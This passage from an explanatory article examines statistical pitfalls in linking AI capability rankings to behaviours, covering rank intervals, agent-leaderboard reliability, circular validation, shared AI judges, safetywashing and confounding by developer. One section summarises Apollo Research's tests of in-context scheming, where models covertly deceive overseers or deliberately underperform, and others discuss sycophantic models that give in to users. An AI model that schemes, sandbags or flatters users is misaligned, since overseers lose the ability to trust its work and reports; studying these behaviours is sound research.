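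A rank interval avoids this. The analyst draws a plausible true score for each model from its range of error, ranks the models on the drawn scores, and repeats this thousands of times. If a model ranks between second and sixth in 95% of the draws, its rank interval is 2 to 6. The analyst can do the same calculation with the ECI's plausible sets of values.

The same draws can be used to show how uncertain a claim about a capability effect is. In the invented honesty study, Cedar scored 62% and Alder Large 68% on 200 mathematics problems. If the scores are treated as independent, there is about a one in ten chance that Cedar is actually better at mathematics. Swapping their ranks would raise the rank correlation with honesty from 0.9 to 1. Alder Large and Birch New have about the same chance of being in the wrong order, and swapping them would lower the correlation to 0.7. The researcher can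 compute the correlation for every draw and report the spread, which reflects the uncertainty from the choice of mathematics questions but not from having only five models.

### What limits an agent leaderboard

These standard errors estimate how much scores would vary with new questions in the same harness. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, October 2026) examines how well a ranking would hold up if the harness or the benchmark changed too. It covers 30,859 runs on 22 agent benchmarks, though nearly all the runs come from the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, with 54 models and 13 harnesses. It counts the same model at two levels of reasoning effort as two models.

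They used generalizability theory, a method from educational testing that splits the variation in scores by its source. Some models are better in general. Some do particularly well on certain tasks, and some suit certain harnesses. Only the first kind of difference should count in a ranking of models. For a single benchmark, reliability is the share that it makes up of all the variation affecting the order:

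reliability = V_M / (V_M + V_MT/t + V_MH/h + V_R/(th))

V_M is the variance between models overall, V_MT is the variance from some models suiting particular tasks, V_MH is the variance from some models suiting particular harnesses, and V_R is the remaining variance. The test uses t tasks and h harnesses. A harness that helps all models equally adds nothing to these terms, since it doesn't affect the models' order.

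The formula shows why adding tasks may raise reliability only slightly. With invented values of 1 for V_M and V_MH and 20 for V_MT and V_R, reliability in one harness is 0.42 with 100 tasks and 0.48 with 400. Adding more tasks can't raise it above 0.5, because V_MH/h stays at 1 with one harness. Running the original 100 tasks in four harnesses also takes 400 runs per model, but it raises reliability to 0.67.

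On the nine real benchmarks, reliability when ranking models ranged from 0.148 to 0.841. Adding unlimited similar tasks would have raised it by at most about 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of using websites, the increase would have been only from 0.148 to 0.153, because the benchmark already had 300 tasks but only two harnesses. When Hardy and colleagues ranked combinations of model and harness instead, reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994. Artificial Analysis' list of coding agents ranks such combinations, including GPT-5.5 in Codex and Opus 4.8 in Claude Code. A list like this can be a dependable guide to which product to buy without reliably showing which developer has the stronger model.

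Hardy and colleagues also estimated how closely two harnesses' rankings of the same models on the same tasks would match, with 1 meaning full agreement. The estimates ranged from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. Across the nine benchmarks, the data could not show whether models or harnesses differed more in overall performance. There was an 84% probability that harnesses differed more than models in which tasks they helped to solve. A harness can therefore change which tasks a model completes without much changing how many it completes.

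Each benchmark had only two or three harnesses, too few to estimate precisely how much harnesses vary. For Online-Mind2Web, the 95% interval around the agreement of 0.151 runs from 0.004 to 0.577. The exact figures deserve little weight, but the contrast between ranking models and ranking combinations appears on all nine benchmarks. A test that easily separates models of very different strength may be unreliable for close rivals, so a reliability figure from one panel of models can't be assumed to hold for another.

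Spreading the same number of tasks over several benchmarks improves reliability more than adding tasks to one. For a ranking meant to hold across different kinds of agent work, Hardy and colleagues project that reliability would rise from about 0.44 with one benchmark to 0.75 with all nine. Running about 14 tasks from each benchmark would give a reliability of roughly 0.71 and cost $8,144, compared with over $47,000 for the full set. These projections assume that the benchmarks are similarly informative, and that enough models and harnesses appear on several of them to link the results.

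They checked their adjusted ranking against four benchmarks that they had left out of the analysis. They used Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The adjusted ranking averaged 0.79, compared with 0.46 for a ranking by plain average score. If there are no ties, the adjusted ranking agreed with the benchmarks on about 89% of pairs, and the plain average on 73%. Three of the four comparisons included only six or seven models, so the advantage is uncertain. Even in the adjusted ranking, many neighbouring models had close to a 50% chance of being in the right order.

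## When the ranking and the evidence are the same result

It is circular to rank models by a result and then use the same result, or one that overlaps with it, as evidence of a capability effect, even if the result is perfectly reliable. Suppose a researcher ranks models by a result R and then reports that R rises with capability. She has compared a ranking with itself, so every difference in rank is zero and Spearman's ρ is 1. It would also be 1 if R were random numbers.

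If the researcher in the invented honesty study used her honesty scores to rank the five models by capability, Birch New would come first and Cedar second. She could then write that the two most capable models were also the two most honest, but she could have written the same whatever the results were. Few people would do this openly, but it is easy to do by accident when wording a conclusion. For example, she might start calling Birch New and Cedar "the frontier models" only because they did best on her honesty test, even though Alder Large beats Cedar at both mathematics and programming.

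One check is to replace the outcome with random numbers and repeat the whole procedure, including the step that orders the models. Over many repetitions, the correlations should average zero. If they average well above zero, the procedure is producing the correlation.

### An index that contains the outcome

Circularity is harder to notice when the outcome is only one part of the capability measure. Suppose an index is the plain average M of k benchmark scores, and the outcome X₁ is one of them. To isolate the effect of the overlap, assume that the scores are unrelated and that each has a variance of 1. X₁ makes up 1/k of the average and has nothing to do with the rest, so its covariance with M is 1/k. The variance of M is also 1/k, because it is the sum of k terms that each contribute 1/k². A correlation is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, so

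corr(X₁, M) = (1/k) / (1 × √(1/k)) = 1/√k

That correlation is 0.71 for an index of two benchmarks, 0.50 for four and 0.16 for forty. If the scores follow a normal distribution, rank correlations are slightly lower, at 0.69, 0.48 and 0.15. Someone who compares a property unrelated to capability with a four-part index that includes it should therefore expect a correlation of about 0.5. Unequal weights can raise the correlation further. If the property counts for half of the four-part index and the other three benchmarks share the rest equally, the expected correlation is 0.87.

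In the honesty study, averaging mathematics, programming and honesty gives Alder Small 50.3, Birch Old 53.0, Cedar 57.0, Alder Large 68.3 and Birch New 69.3. This order has a correlation of 0.9 with honesty, compared with 0.15 for the average of mathematics and programming alone.

Scores on real benchmarks are usually correlated, which changes the calculation. If every pair of scores has the same correlation r, the outcome's correlation with an average of k benchmarks that includes it is √((1 + (k − 1)r)/k). Its correlation with the average of the other k − 1 benchmarks is r√(k − 1)/√(1 + (k − 2)r).

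| Benchmarks in the index | Correlation between each pair | Outcome included | Outcome left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 40 | 0 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 40 | 0.2 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| 40 | 0.7 | 0.84 | 0.83 |

Overlap is the biggest problem when the index is small and the outcome is unlike the other benchmarks. In an index as broad as the ECI, one overlapping benchmark among about forty usually matters little, although some benchmarks influence the ECI much more than others. Benchmarks with different names can also overlap, because one may be a revision of another or may score the same questions differently.

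### Tests that share a judge

Two benchmarks can have no questions in common and still share a source of error. If the same language model grades both and gives higher marks to long, confident answers, models that write that way gain on both. Suppose each score is the sum of the quality the test is meant to measure and the same style bonus, and that the two qualities and the bonus are all uncorrelated. The correlation between the scores is then the share of each score's variance that comes from the bonus. If that share is a third, the correlation is 0.33, even though the two qualities are unrelated.

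In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of effect in the results of 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 about capability and 39 about safety. They labelled each benchmark with a concept, such as reasoning, refusal or bias, according to what its makers said it measured. They then dropped four saturated benchmarks and four with output-formatting problems, and calculated how similarly the remaining 48 ranked the models.

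For the benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, they used a single regression to estimate how sharing a concept and sharing a scoring format each affected the agreement between two benchmarks. With three formats (multiple choice, free answers matched against a key, and free answers graded by an AI judge), the coefficient was 0.275 for a shared format and 0.138 for a shared concept. When they distinguished only between AI judges and everything else, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the coefficient for concept fell to −0.058. Whether an AI judge had scored both benchmarks therefore predicted their agreement better than whether they were about the same thing.

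This doesn't prove that the judges' preferences caused the agreement. Benchmarks with AI judges also tend to call for longer, more open answers, which some models may be better at writing. If most of the judged benchmarks were also refusal benchmarks, it would be hard to separate the effects of format and concept in the regression. But Desai and colleagues found a similar pattern in tests of bias, where the race and gender versions of one benchmark agreed more closely than two different benchmarks of gender bias did.

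If an honesty test and a capability benchmark both use AI judges, part of any correlation between their results may come from the grading. It is therefore safer to compare an AI-judged honesty test with capability benchmarks that a program scores against known answers.

### Trying measures until one fits

A researcher can also create circularity by choosing a capability measure after seeing the outcome. Three models can be ranked in six orders, so a measure unrelated to the outcome has a one in six chance of giving the order she hopes for. If she tries four independent measures of this kind, the chance that at least one gives that order is 1 − (5/6)⁴, or about 52%.

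Having five models does not make a chance match less likely in the honesty study. Of the 30 orders that respect both developers' own rankings, five have a correlation of at least 0.9 with honesty. These are the honesty order itself and the four that swap one pair of neighbours. That is again one in six, so if the 30 orders are equally likely, four independent measures again give a 52% chance of at least one correlation that high.

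Real capability measures partly agree, so four of them give the researcher fewer than four independent chances. But she has many more than four to choose from. She could use release date, an Arena list, any version of the Intelligence Index or any single benchmark, and many benchmarks can be run with several harnesses and levels of reasoning effort.

None of this requires dishonesty. Suppose she first orders the models by programming and finds a correlation of −0.3. She notices that Cedar is last, which seems wrong for a model with a good reputation, so she switches to mathematics and gets 0.9. Her reason for switching may be good, but if programming had given 0.9, she would probably not have questioned Cedar's position.

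### When the outcome is itself an ability

Forecasting, translation and chess are all part of a model's capability, so the claim that more capable models forecast better is close to true by definition. It means that models that are better at other tasks also tend to be better at forecasting. That can still be worth knowing, especially if the link is weak or has exceptions, but it isn't evidence that capability affects a separate property. Replacing the forecasting scores with random numbers won't reveal this problem, because the correlation is real and only its interpretation is wrong.

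Some results seem to measure a model's character but depend heavily on its ability. In one question from BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, with a difference in average correlation of 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). They also note that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that developers publish with a new commercial model. If it rises from one model to the next, better reasoning may fully explain the rise.

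Greater ability can also lower a score. In DecodingTrust-Fair, a model predicts from a person's race, gender, age and education whether that person earns more than $50,000 a year. It loses points if its predictions differ between groups. A model that has learned more about real inequality may therefore do worse, and scores on the benchmark were more closely related to scores on knowledge tests than to scores on other tests of bias. A finding that more capable models are less fair on this benchmark could reflect only their greater knowledge.

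The invented honesty test avoids the simplest version of this problem because a model earns its point by keeping to the answer it gave without pressure, whether or not that answer was right. A test that required the true answer would reward knowledge as well as honesty. Knowledge may still help a little, since a model that is confident of a fact may be less likely to change its answer under pressure.

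Philosophers and critics of benchmarks also use "circularity" for something much broader. Kalaitzidis (2026), in *The Evaluation Trap*, argues that benchmarks gradually redefine the abilities they test. Developers optimise for what a benchmark can detect, and researchers come to treat success on it as the ability itself, then build the next benchmark on that narrower idea. Kalaitzidis distinguishes this from contamination and from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops working well once people aim for it. Kalaitzidis claims that the definition of the ability changes too, whereas under Goodhart's law it stays the same while the measure drifts away from it.

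That claim and the statistical fault are independent. Two benchmarks with no shared questions, judges or developers could both rest on the same narrow idea of reasoning, yet a correlation between them would not be statistically circular. A researcher can also use the same score twice even if the benchmark captures its concept perfectly. Anyone with the data can fix the statistical fault by recomputing the result. Kalaitzidis supports the claim with an argument and a close reading of one research proposal, not with measurements of models. This is a reason to think about what a benchmark leaves out, but it can't show that any particular correlation is wrong.

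### Checking an index against its own contents

Makers of an index often support it by showing that it agrees with other measures. If those measures are parts of the index, some agreement is inevitable. Epoch AI calculated the correlation between the ECI and each of about 15 benchmarks that it uses as inputs. The median was 0.90 and the range was 0.46 to 0.96. Epoch says strong correlations are expected because the benchmarks are inputs to the index.

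The 0.90 probably comes mostly from agreement between the benchmarks, and little of it from the overlap. By the formula above, a benchmark with the typical correlation of 0.73 to 14 others would correlate at about 0.86 with the average of all 15, and at about 0.84 with the average of the other 14. But the 0.90 adds almost no evidence beyond that agreement. The lowest value is more informative than the median, because on a benchmark with a correlation of 0.46, the ECI is a poor guide to how models rank.

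A validation can also be too easy to pass even when the ranking and the evidence don't overlap. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates a capability scale from 4,605 benchmark scores for 782 models, in order to measure how fast the price of AI services falls at constant quality. The scale had a rank correlation of 0.88 with release date, 0.93 with the ECI and 0.70 with Arena's human votes. Zhu calls these correlations the least informative part of the audit and concedes that "almost any competent capability measure would pass these checks".

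A wide range of release dates inflates these correlations, just as it inflates correlations between benchmarks. If two measures each correlate at 0.88 with release date and have nothing else in common, they correlate with each other at 0.88², or about 0.77. Zhu's scores also came from the same Epoch AI collection that supplies the ECI, which further weakens the check against the ECI.

Zhu's stricter check used answers to individual questions on five benchmarks. The models' order within a benchmark had a median correlation of 0.73 with their order on the capability scale, but on chess puzzles it was only 0.10. That result is much more informative about where the scale can be trusted than the correlation with release date.

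Agreement on ranks also can't show that an index is an interval scale. When Zhu left out six benchmarks that showed signs of contamination, the new ranking had a 0.998 correlation with the old one. But on one of the paper's three methods, the estimated yearly fall in prices shrank from about 59% to about 32%, because the distances between models had changed.

A more demanding validation would use the index to predict results that were not used to build it, and would compare only models released within a few months of each other. The second restriction removes most of the effect of release date on the correlation, but it also leaves fewer models, so the correlation will be less certain.

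### How two studies ordered their models

Papers often report, without naming a capability measure, that some behaviour is strongest in the most capable models. The capability ranking may still come from a source other than the reported result, though the omission looks suspicious.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether Anthropic's models can report on their own internal states. He recorded a model's activity pattern when it read a word and subtracted the average pattern for other words. He then added the difference to the model's activity while asking whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed the injection and named the word in about 20% of trials. They almost never reported an injected thought when there was none.

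The paper calls Opus 4 and 4.1 the most capable models tested and suggests that general improvements in intelligence help introspection. It gives no capability scores, but it lists the nine commercial models by release date and says this order largely reflects capability. The main exception it names is Claude Opus 3, which beats some later models in certain areas. The claim is not circular, because the order doesn't depend on the introspection results. All nine models also come from one developer, and few people would dispute that its newest large models were its most capable.

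The evidence that more capable models are better at introspection is weaker than it may sound. It consists of Opus 4 and 4.1 coming top, since Lindsey states that performance did not strongly correlate with capability among the other models. If introspection had nothing to do with capability, two models named in advance would take the top two of nine places by luck one time in 36. But Opus 4.1 is a close successor to Opus 4, and if the pair counts as one model, its chance of coming first is one in eight. Training after the main run also affected performance. Versions of some older models that Anthropic had trained not to refuse did better than the commercial versions, which were reluctant to take part.

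Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming, published *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* in June 2025. Scheming here means covertly pursuing a goal against the wishes of the people in charge, for example by deceiving them or deliberately doing badly on a test. The claim in the title is based on comparing newer models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with one older model from the same developer, so "more capable" in practice means newer. Ordering models by age is also independent of the scheming results, and it needs no ranking across developers.

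On average, the newer models schemed more, but the results differed widely between tasks. Some newer models schemed significantly more than the baseline on one task and significantly less on another. Apollo also compared the released Claude Opus 4 with an earlier version. When the instructions did not press the model to pursue its goal at all costs, the released version schemed about half as often. The two versions were probably similar in capability, so the difference suggests that training can change the rate of scheming a good deal without changing capability much.

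The evidence supports the claim that newer models schemed more often in these tests, but it is weaker support for the claim that they are "better" at scheming. Apollo Research concedes that its tests don't separate the ability to scheme from the willingness to do it. A model that schemes in 70% of trials isn't necessarily better at it than one that schemes in 30%, because the second may be less willing. Apollo also describes the newer models' plans as more strategic and rigorous. That is probably true, but planning well is part of what people mean by capability, so it is almost true by definition that more capable models plan better.

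### Correlation as a test of safety benchmarks

Looking for a correlation with capability can also be the right check. If a benchmark is presented as a measure of safety but ranks models in the same order as ordinary capability tests, a developer can score higher on it by building a more capable model. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is named after the practice of presenting such gains as progress on safety.

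They began with 26 chat models' scores on 12 capability benchmarks. They put each benchmark's scores on a common scale and extracted the first principal component, which explained about 71% of the variation. Each model's value on this component became its capability score. They then calculated the rank correlation between the capability scores and the scores on each safety benchmark, rescoring the safety benchmarks where necessary so that higher always meant safer. None of the safety benchmarks had contributed to the capability scores.

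| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning human votes | 0.62 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving less harmfully in text games | −0.50 |
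| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user prefers | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined mostly tracked general capability. They suggest that some are examples of the jangle fallacy, the belief that two things differ because they have different names. Unlike the sycophancy result, the WMDP result is nearly a matter of definition, since WMDP is a knowledge test with the scoring reversed. On sycophancy, the more capable of these models gave in to users more often, the opposite of what the honesty researcher would like to write. But the models were from 2024 and earlier, and some were very small, so the figure may no longer hold.

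Their clearest example concerns calibration, or how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. The Brier score averages the squared difference between the stated probability of an answer and the outcome, counted as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so lower scores are better. A perfectly calibrated model that is always 90% confident scores 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, while an equally well calibrated model that is always 60% confident scores 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Across chat models, better Brier scores had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a measure of calibration error alone.

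A high correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark measures only capability. Stronger models may really be more truthful, or the developers with the strongest models may also have worked hardest on truthfulness. A rank correlation also ignores the size of the differences between scores. In *the bitter lesson for ai safety research*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, a commenter who appears to be one of the paper's contributors points out that a benchmark may be hard to misuse even if the correlation is high. If safety scores rise only from 70 to 72 between the weakest and strongest models, a safety technique that adds ten points will still stand out. A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good either, because a benchmark with random scores would also have one.

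The scoring format may also explain some of the pattern. Ren and colleagues used a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, and many standard capability tests are also multiple choice, while the jailbreak tests are scored on free-form answers. But format can't be the whole explanation, because MT-Bench, in which an AI judge grades open conversations, had a correlation of 0.79.

Later studies support the general idea but not a fixed list of benchmarks it applies to. Desai and colleagues found, with newer models, that benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability benchmarks than to other benchmarks with the same label. Some of these relationships were negative. Their main findings held both for models released before October 2024 and for later ones. Another audit, *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), found that a correlation of −0.45 across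 21 models weakened to −0.16 when the panel grew to 40.

*PropensityBench* (2025), a test of models' inclination towards unsafe behaviour, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and Arena ratings, and concluded that capability and safety are largely separate. The ranking came from outside the study, so the result isn't circular. But Ren and colleagues had treated the same Arena ratings as a safety benchmark, because they show how well models match human preferences. The ratings had a correlation of 0.62 with the capability score, so a weak relationship with Arena ratings is only moderate evidence of a weak relationship with capability.

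### Keeping the ranking separate from the result

The most direct remedy is to choose an outside capability measure before collecting the outcome, and to record its version and date. This prevents researchers from searching for a convenient ranking, and it prevents overlap if the measure doesn't contain the outcome. However, a shared judge can still affect both, and an outcome that is itself an ability is still an ability. The chosen measure may also lack scores for some of the models, or half of them may be at its ceiling.

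A researcher can then change the plan, as long as she also reports the result under the original one so that readers can judge whether her reason is good enough. Zhu had registered a plan for the price index, but found that the price data for August 2026 came from a different kind of source than the data for earlier months. Zhu therefore ended the main analysis in July, overriding a rule set before looking at the August results, and reported both versions. The estimated annual fall in price was about 40% without August and about 52% with it.

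If the only suitable index contains the outcome, the researcher can recompute the index without that benchmark. For a plain average of k benchmarks, she multiplies the average by k, subtracts the outcome score and divides by k − 1. Birch New's three-test average of 69.3 becomes 62.5 without honesty. She has to refit the ECI, because each benchmark affects the estimates for many models. Removing one may leave some models with too few scores, or weaken the connection between old and new models. She must also decide which closely related benchmarks to remove. If she studies ten outcomes, she may get ten slightly different capability orderings, which makes the outcomes harder to compare.

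If the same judge scores both tests, one of them should be scored a different way. A program can cheaply score short factual answers, but it can't score the tone of a conversation. Human graders can score both, though they cost more and have their own tastes. A partial check is to grade a sample with a second, unrelated judge and see whether the correlation remains.

Reporting the result under several measures shows how much it depends on the choice of measure. The honesty researcher would report 0.9 with mathematics, −0.3 with programming and 0.15 with their average, and she would have to drop her claim about more capable models. Agreement across several measures would be more encouraging, but the measures often share benchmarks, so three indices that agree may not be three separate pieces of evidence.

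If she still wants to emphasise the highest correlation, she has to allow for having looked at more than one. If honesty were unrelated to capability, a correlation of at least 0.9 with mathematics would occur in five of the 120 possible orders of honesty scores, or 4.2%. A correlation that high with either mathematics or programming would occur in ten of them, or 8.3%. For a larger study, a computer can shuffle the outcome among the models thousands of times and record the highest correlation with any measure each time. The correction is valid only if it covers every measure she tried, including those she discarded.

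## Separating capability from the developer

A capability ranking can be independent of the result and still mislead, because capability varies with other factors. Higher-ranked models in a panel also tend to come from certain developers, to be newer, and to reason at length before answering. They have often had more post-training, which is training after the main run that teaches a model to follow instructions and behave as its developer wants. Any of these factors could change a model's honesty by itself. A factor that varies with the supposed cause and also affects the outcome is called a confounder.

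### How pooling can reverse a correlation

Take two invented developers with three models each.

| Model | Capability rank | Outcome rank |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | 3 |
| A2 | 2 | 2 |
| A3 | 3 | 1 |
| B1 | 4 | 6 |
| B2 | 5 | 5 |
| B3 | 6 | 4 |

Within each developer, the outcome falls as capability rises, so Spearman's ρ is −1. With all six models pooled, the squared rank differences add to 16, so ρ = 1 − 96/210, or about +0.54.

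The sign changes because B's models rank higher on both capability and outcome. When there are no ties, the coefficient is a sum divided by its largest possible value, which is 17.5 for six models. Each model contributes the product of its difference from the average capability rank and its difference from the average outcome rank. The gap between the developers contributes 13.5 to the sum and the order within them contributes −4, so the coefficient is 9.5/17.5. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

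The pooled figure is better for predicting a model's outcome from its capability rank alone. To estimate what happens when a developer makes its models more capable, it is better to compare models within each developer, since B may simply put more work into the outcome. That comparison can still mislead, because B's higher average could be a real benefit of capability while something else, such as a change in training, lowers the outcome from model to model within each developer.

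Such reversals also occur in real data. *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (2026) examines whether the similarity of two languages inside a model predicts how well training in one carries over to the other. For recognising names, one similarity measure had correlations with performance of +0.60, +0.37 and +0.51 in three models. Pooling all 396 results gave a correlation of −0.18, because the model with the highest average similarity had the lowest average performance.

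Pooling can also hide a relationship. *Structure, Association, and Decision Value* (2026) pools results from several African languages. Adjusting for language reduced one statistic's correlation with the outcome from 0.30 to 0.06, but moved another's from −0.01 to −0.13. A researcher who adjusts only the correlations that look strong at first would miss relationships like the second.

### Release date, post-training and reasoning

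*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) compared how 106 models answer "Is Luna the better choice?" and "Luna is the better choice, right?" In five of six model families, older releases agreed more often with the second wording and newer ones agreed less often. Within the six families, the average correlation between release order and the difference in agreement between the two wordings was −0.50.

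Parikh does not report this as a capability effect, because the data can't separate capability from release date. Newer models are usually more capable, and developers don't publish the sizes of closed models. Newer models also reason more before answering, and one developer has documented a change in its training after a version of GPT-4o became sycophantic in April 2025. The test also changed, from a limit of 512 tokens per answer in July to 8,192 for later models and reasoning models.

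Exceptions can narrow down a few of these explanations. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1 don't reason before answering, yet they agreed with the second wording 28 and 16 points less often than with the first. DeepSeek v3.2 can reason, but it agreed with the second wording 21 points more often. Reasoning is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the drop in agreement. No such exception separates capability from release date.

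The mix of models within a lineage can also create an apparent trend. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers, such as the name of a tree, and measured how often they gave the same answer as other models. Later releases in six lineages appeared to conform more, with a correlation of −0.27 between release order and originality. No overall trend remained after an adjustment for tier, meaning a model's place in its developer's range. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models still became more conformist, but the latest generation of Claude models became less so.

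### Do more capable models make worse forecasts?

In *Is Capability a Liability?* (May 2026), Merrill, Lee and Karger took more trouble than most to separate capability from the developer. They ranked models by ECI score and asked them to forecast quantities that grow quickly and may then collapse. The panel had 29 models from seven developers, with ECI scores from 114 (GPT-3.5 Turbo) to 155 (Claude Opus 4.6). Most of the analyses use 26 to 30 models, and the main ones use 28.

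The first set of forecasts concerned Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations build cities, trade and fight. Computer players played each game to turn 60. The language models then read a report on the game and forecast each civilisation's treasury, territory, population, number of cities, number of technologies and overall score at seven later points, from turn 90 to turn 270. The outcomes can't have leaked into training data, because the researchers generated the games themselves.

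For each quantity, a model gave five values, which it expected the outcome to fall below with probabilities of 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%. The researchers scored the forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), on which lower is better:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[y ≤ z])² dz

F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be at most z, y is the actual outcome, and 1[y ≤ z] is 1 if y is at most z and 0 otherwise. The Brier score compares F(z) with 1[y ≤ z] at a single threshold z, and the CRPS adds up the results for every possible threshold.

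A positive correlation here means that more capable models forecast better. The correlation fell from +0.67 at turn 90 to −0.42 at turn 270, with a 95% interval from −0.72 to −0.02 for the later figure. The decline came mainly from quantities that can collapse. The final correlation was −0.46 for treasury and −0.36 for territory, but +0.22 for the number of technologies, which can't go down.

Merrill and colleagues then gave the models plain series of numbers, without saying what they measured.

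| Series | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated epidemics that an intervention cuts short | −0.62 | −0.83 to −0.26 |
| Simulated straight-line growth with a sudden drop | +0.61 | +0.30 to +0.82 |
| COVID-19 cases in 60 countries | −0.54 | −0.78 to −0.19 |
| House prices in 19 US metropolitan areas from 2006 | −0.67 | −0.82 to −0.40 |
| Consumer prices in 12 hyperinflations | −0.59 | −0.82 to −0.25 |
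| Measles in US states, 1928–1962, 16 weeks ahead | −0.42 | −0.70 to −0.03 |

The straight-line series help control for confounding as well as for the shape of the data. If some developers' models were just bad at forecasting, or at giving five values in the right format, they should do badly on both the straight-line and the accelerating simulated series. But the correlation changes sign when growth is steady, so a confounder would have to affect forecasts of accelerating growth in particular.

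The researchers chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation series because they knew that the growth trend in each had broken, so those results can't show how often models fail in this way. The measles data include all 1,339 usable series, whether or not the outbreak was severe, and the correlation is still negative.

### The opposite result from the same forecasts

Better and worse depend on the scoring rule. Suppose a treasury ends with 600 gold, and two models had forecast it as follows.

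| Forecast | Brier score at a threshold of 500 | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| 40% chance of 400, 60% chance of 700 | 0.16 | 68 |
| 10% chance of 400, 90% chance of 2,000 | 0.01 | 1,136 |

The second model gave a 90% chance that the treasury would be above 500, and it was, so the model's Brier score is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. Its CRPS is much worse because its forecast for the amount of gold was far too high. Between 400 and 600, the forecast differs from the truth by 0.1, which adds 0.1² × 200 = 2. Between 600 and 2,000, the difference is 0.9, which adds 0.9² × 1,400 = 1,134.

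Merrill and colleagues found much the same in the study when they took the forecasts of the four game quantities that often decline, set each threshold at the median outcome, and calculated Brier scores from the same five values. The correlation with capability was +0.50 under the Brier score and −0.51 under the CRPS. More capable models raised the top of their range to follow the growth but left the bottom about where it was. This made them better at judging whether an outcome would pass a threshold, but when growth stopped, it led to errors that the CRPS penalized very heavily.

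The higher values were partly justified. At turn 270, only 61% of outcomes fell below the models' 90th-percentile forecasts, and more capable models came closer to 90%. The result therefore reflects the size of errors. A hospital that buys beds in proportion to the forecast may care about the CRPS, but one that only has to decide whether to open a ward may do better with the more capable model.

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026), the companion paper on the game benchmark, found that models with higher ECI scores also did better on separate yes-or-no questions, with a correlation of 0.48. Reporting only those results would have led to the opposite conclusion about capability and forecasting, though the ranking of the models would still be sound.

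### Removing the developer step by step

Merrill and colleagues ran several checks on the game results. Some checks start from the four quantities that often decline and others from all six, so the table gives the original correlation for each.

| Check | Models left | Original correlation | Correlation after the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove developer averages | 28 | −0.51 | −0.76 |
| Drop each developer in turn | 18 to 27 | −0.42 | −0.35 to −0.53 |
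| Keep the most capable model in each lineage | 16 | −0.42 | −0.68 |
| Use only OpenAI's models | 10 | −0.51 | −0.80 |
| Use only models that reason by default | 11 | −0.42 | −0.56 |

**Removing developer averages** tests whether general differences between developers create the correlation. In the six-model example, each developer's capability ranks become −1, 0 and 1 and its outcomes become 1, 0 and −1, so the correlation goes from +0.54 to −1. In the study, the correlation was already negative and became stronger, so differences between developers had made it look weaker. The check removes only what all of a developer's models have in common. If a developer changed its post-training between models, the effect of that change remains.

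**Dropping each developer in turn** tests whether one company's models are responsible for a correlation. The game correlation stayed negative every time, though it was no longer statistically significant without Google or without OpenAI. The measles correlation halved, from −0.40 to −0.20, without Mistral's three entries, two of which were the same model under different names. Merrill and colleagues attribute the loss of significance to the smaller panel, but that doesn't explain why the estimate itself halved when 25 of the 28 models remained. They also note that the Mistral models were among the best at forecasting measles and had fairly low ECI scores, which explains the change better. The measles result therefore depends a good deal on one developer.

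**Keeping one model per lineage** avoids counting near-copies as separate evidence. GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, for example, are sizes of one release, and counting them as three makes a result look more certain than it is. Because the result could also depend on which model is kept, the researchers drew 10,000 panels, each with one random model per lineage. The correlation was negative in every panel, with a median of −0.61. The panels still compare models from different developers, so this check can't rule out that differences between developers explain the correlation.

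A stricter version averages each family into a single point. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) does this for a relationship between two measures of how copies of one model behave in a debate. Across seven families the correlation was 0.89, and it stayed at 0.83 or above when any one family was left out. Adjusting for the models' accuracy before the debate reduced it to 0.77, which was no longer significant with only seven points (p = 0.088). The relationship may well be real, but seven families are too few to show that it is separate from capability.

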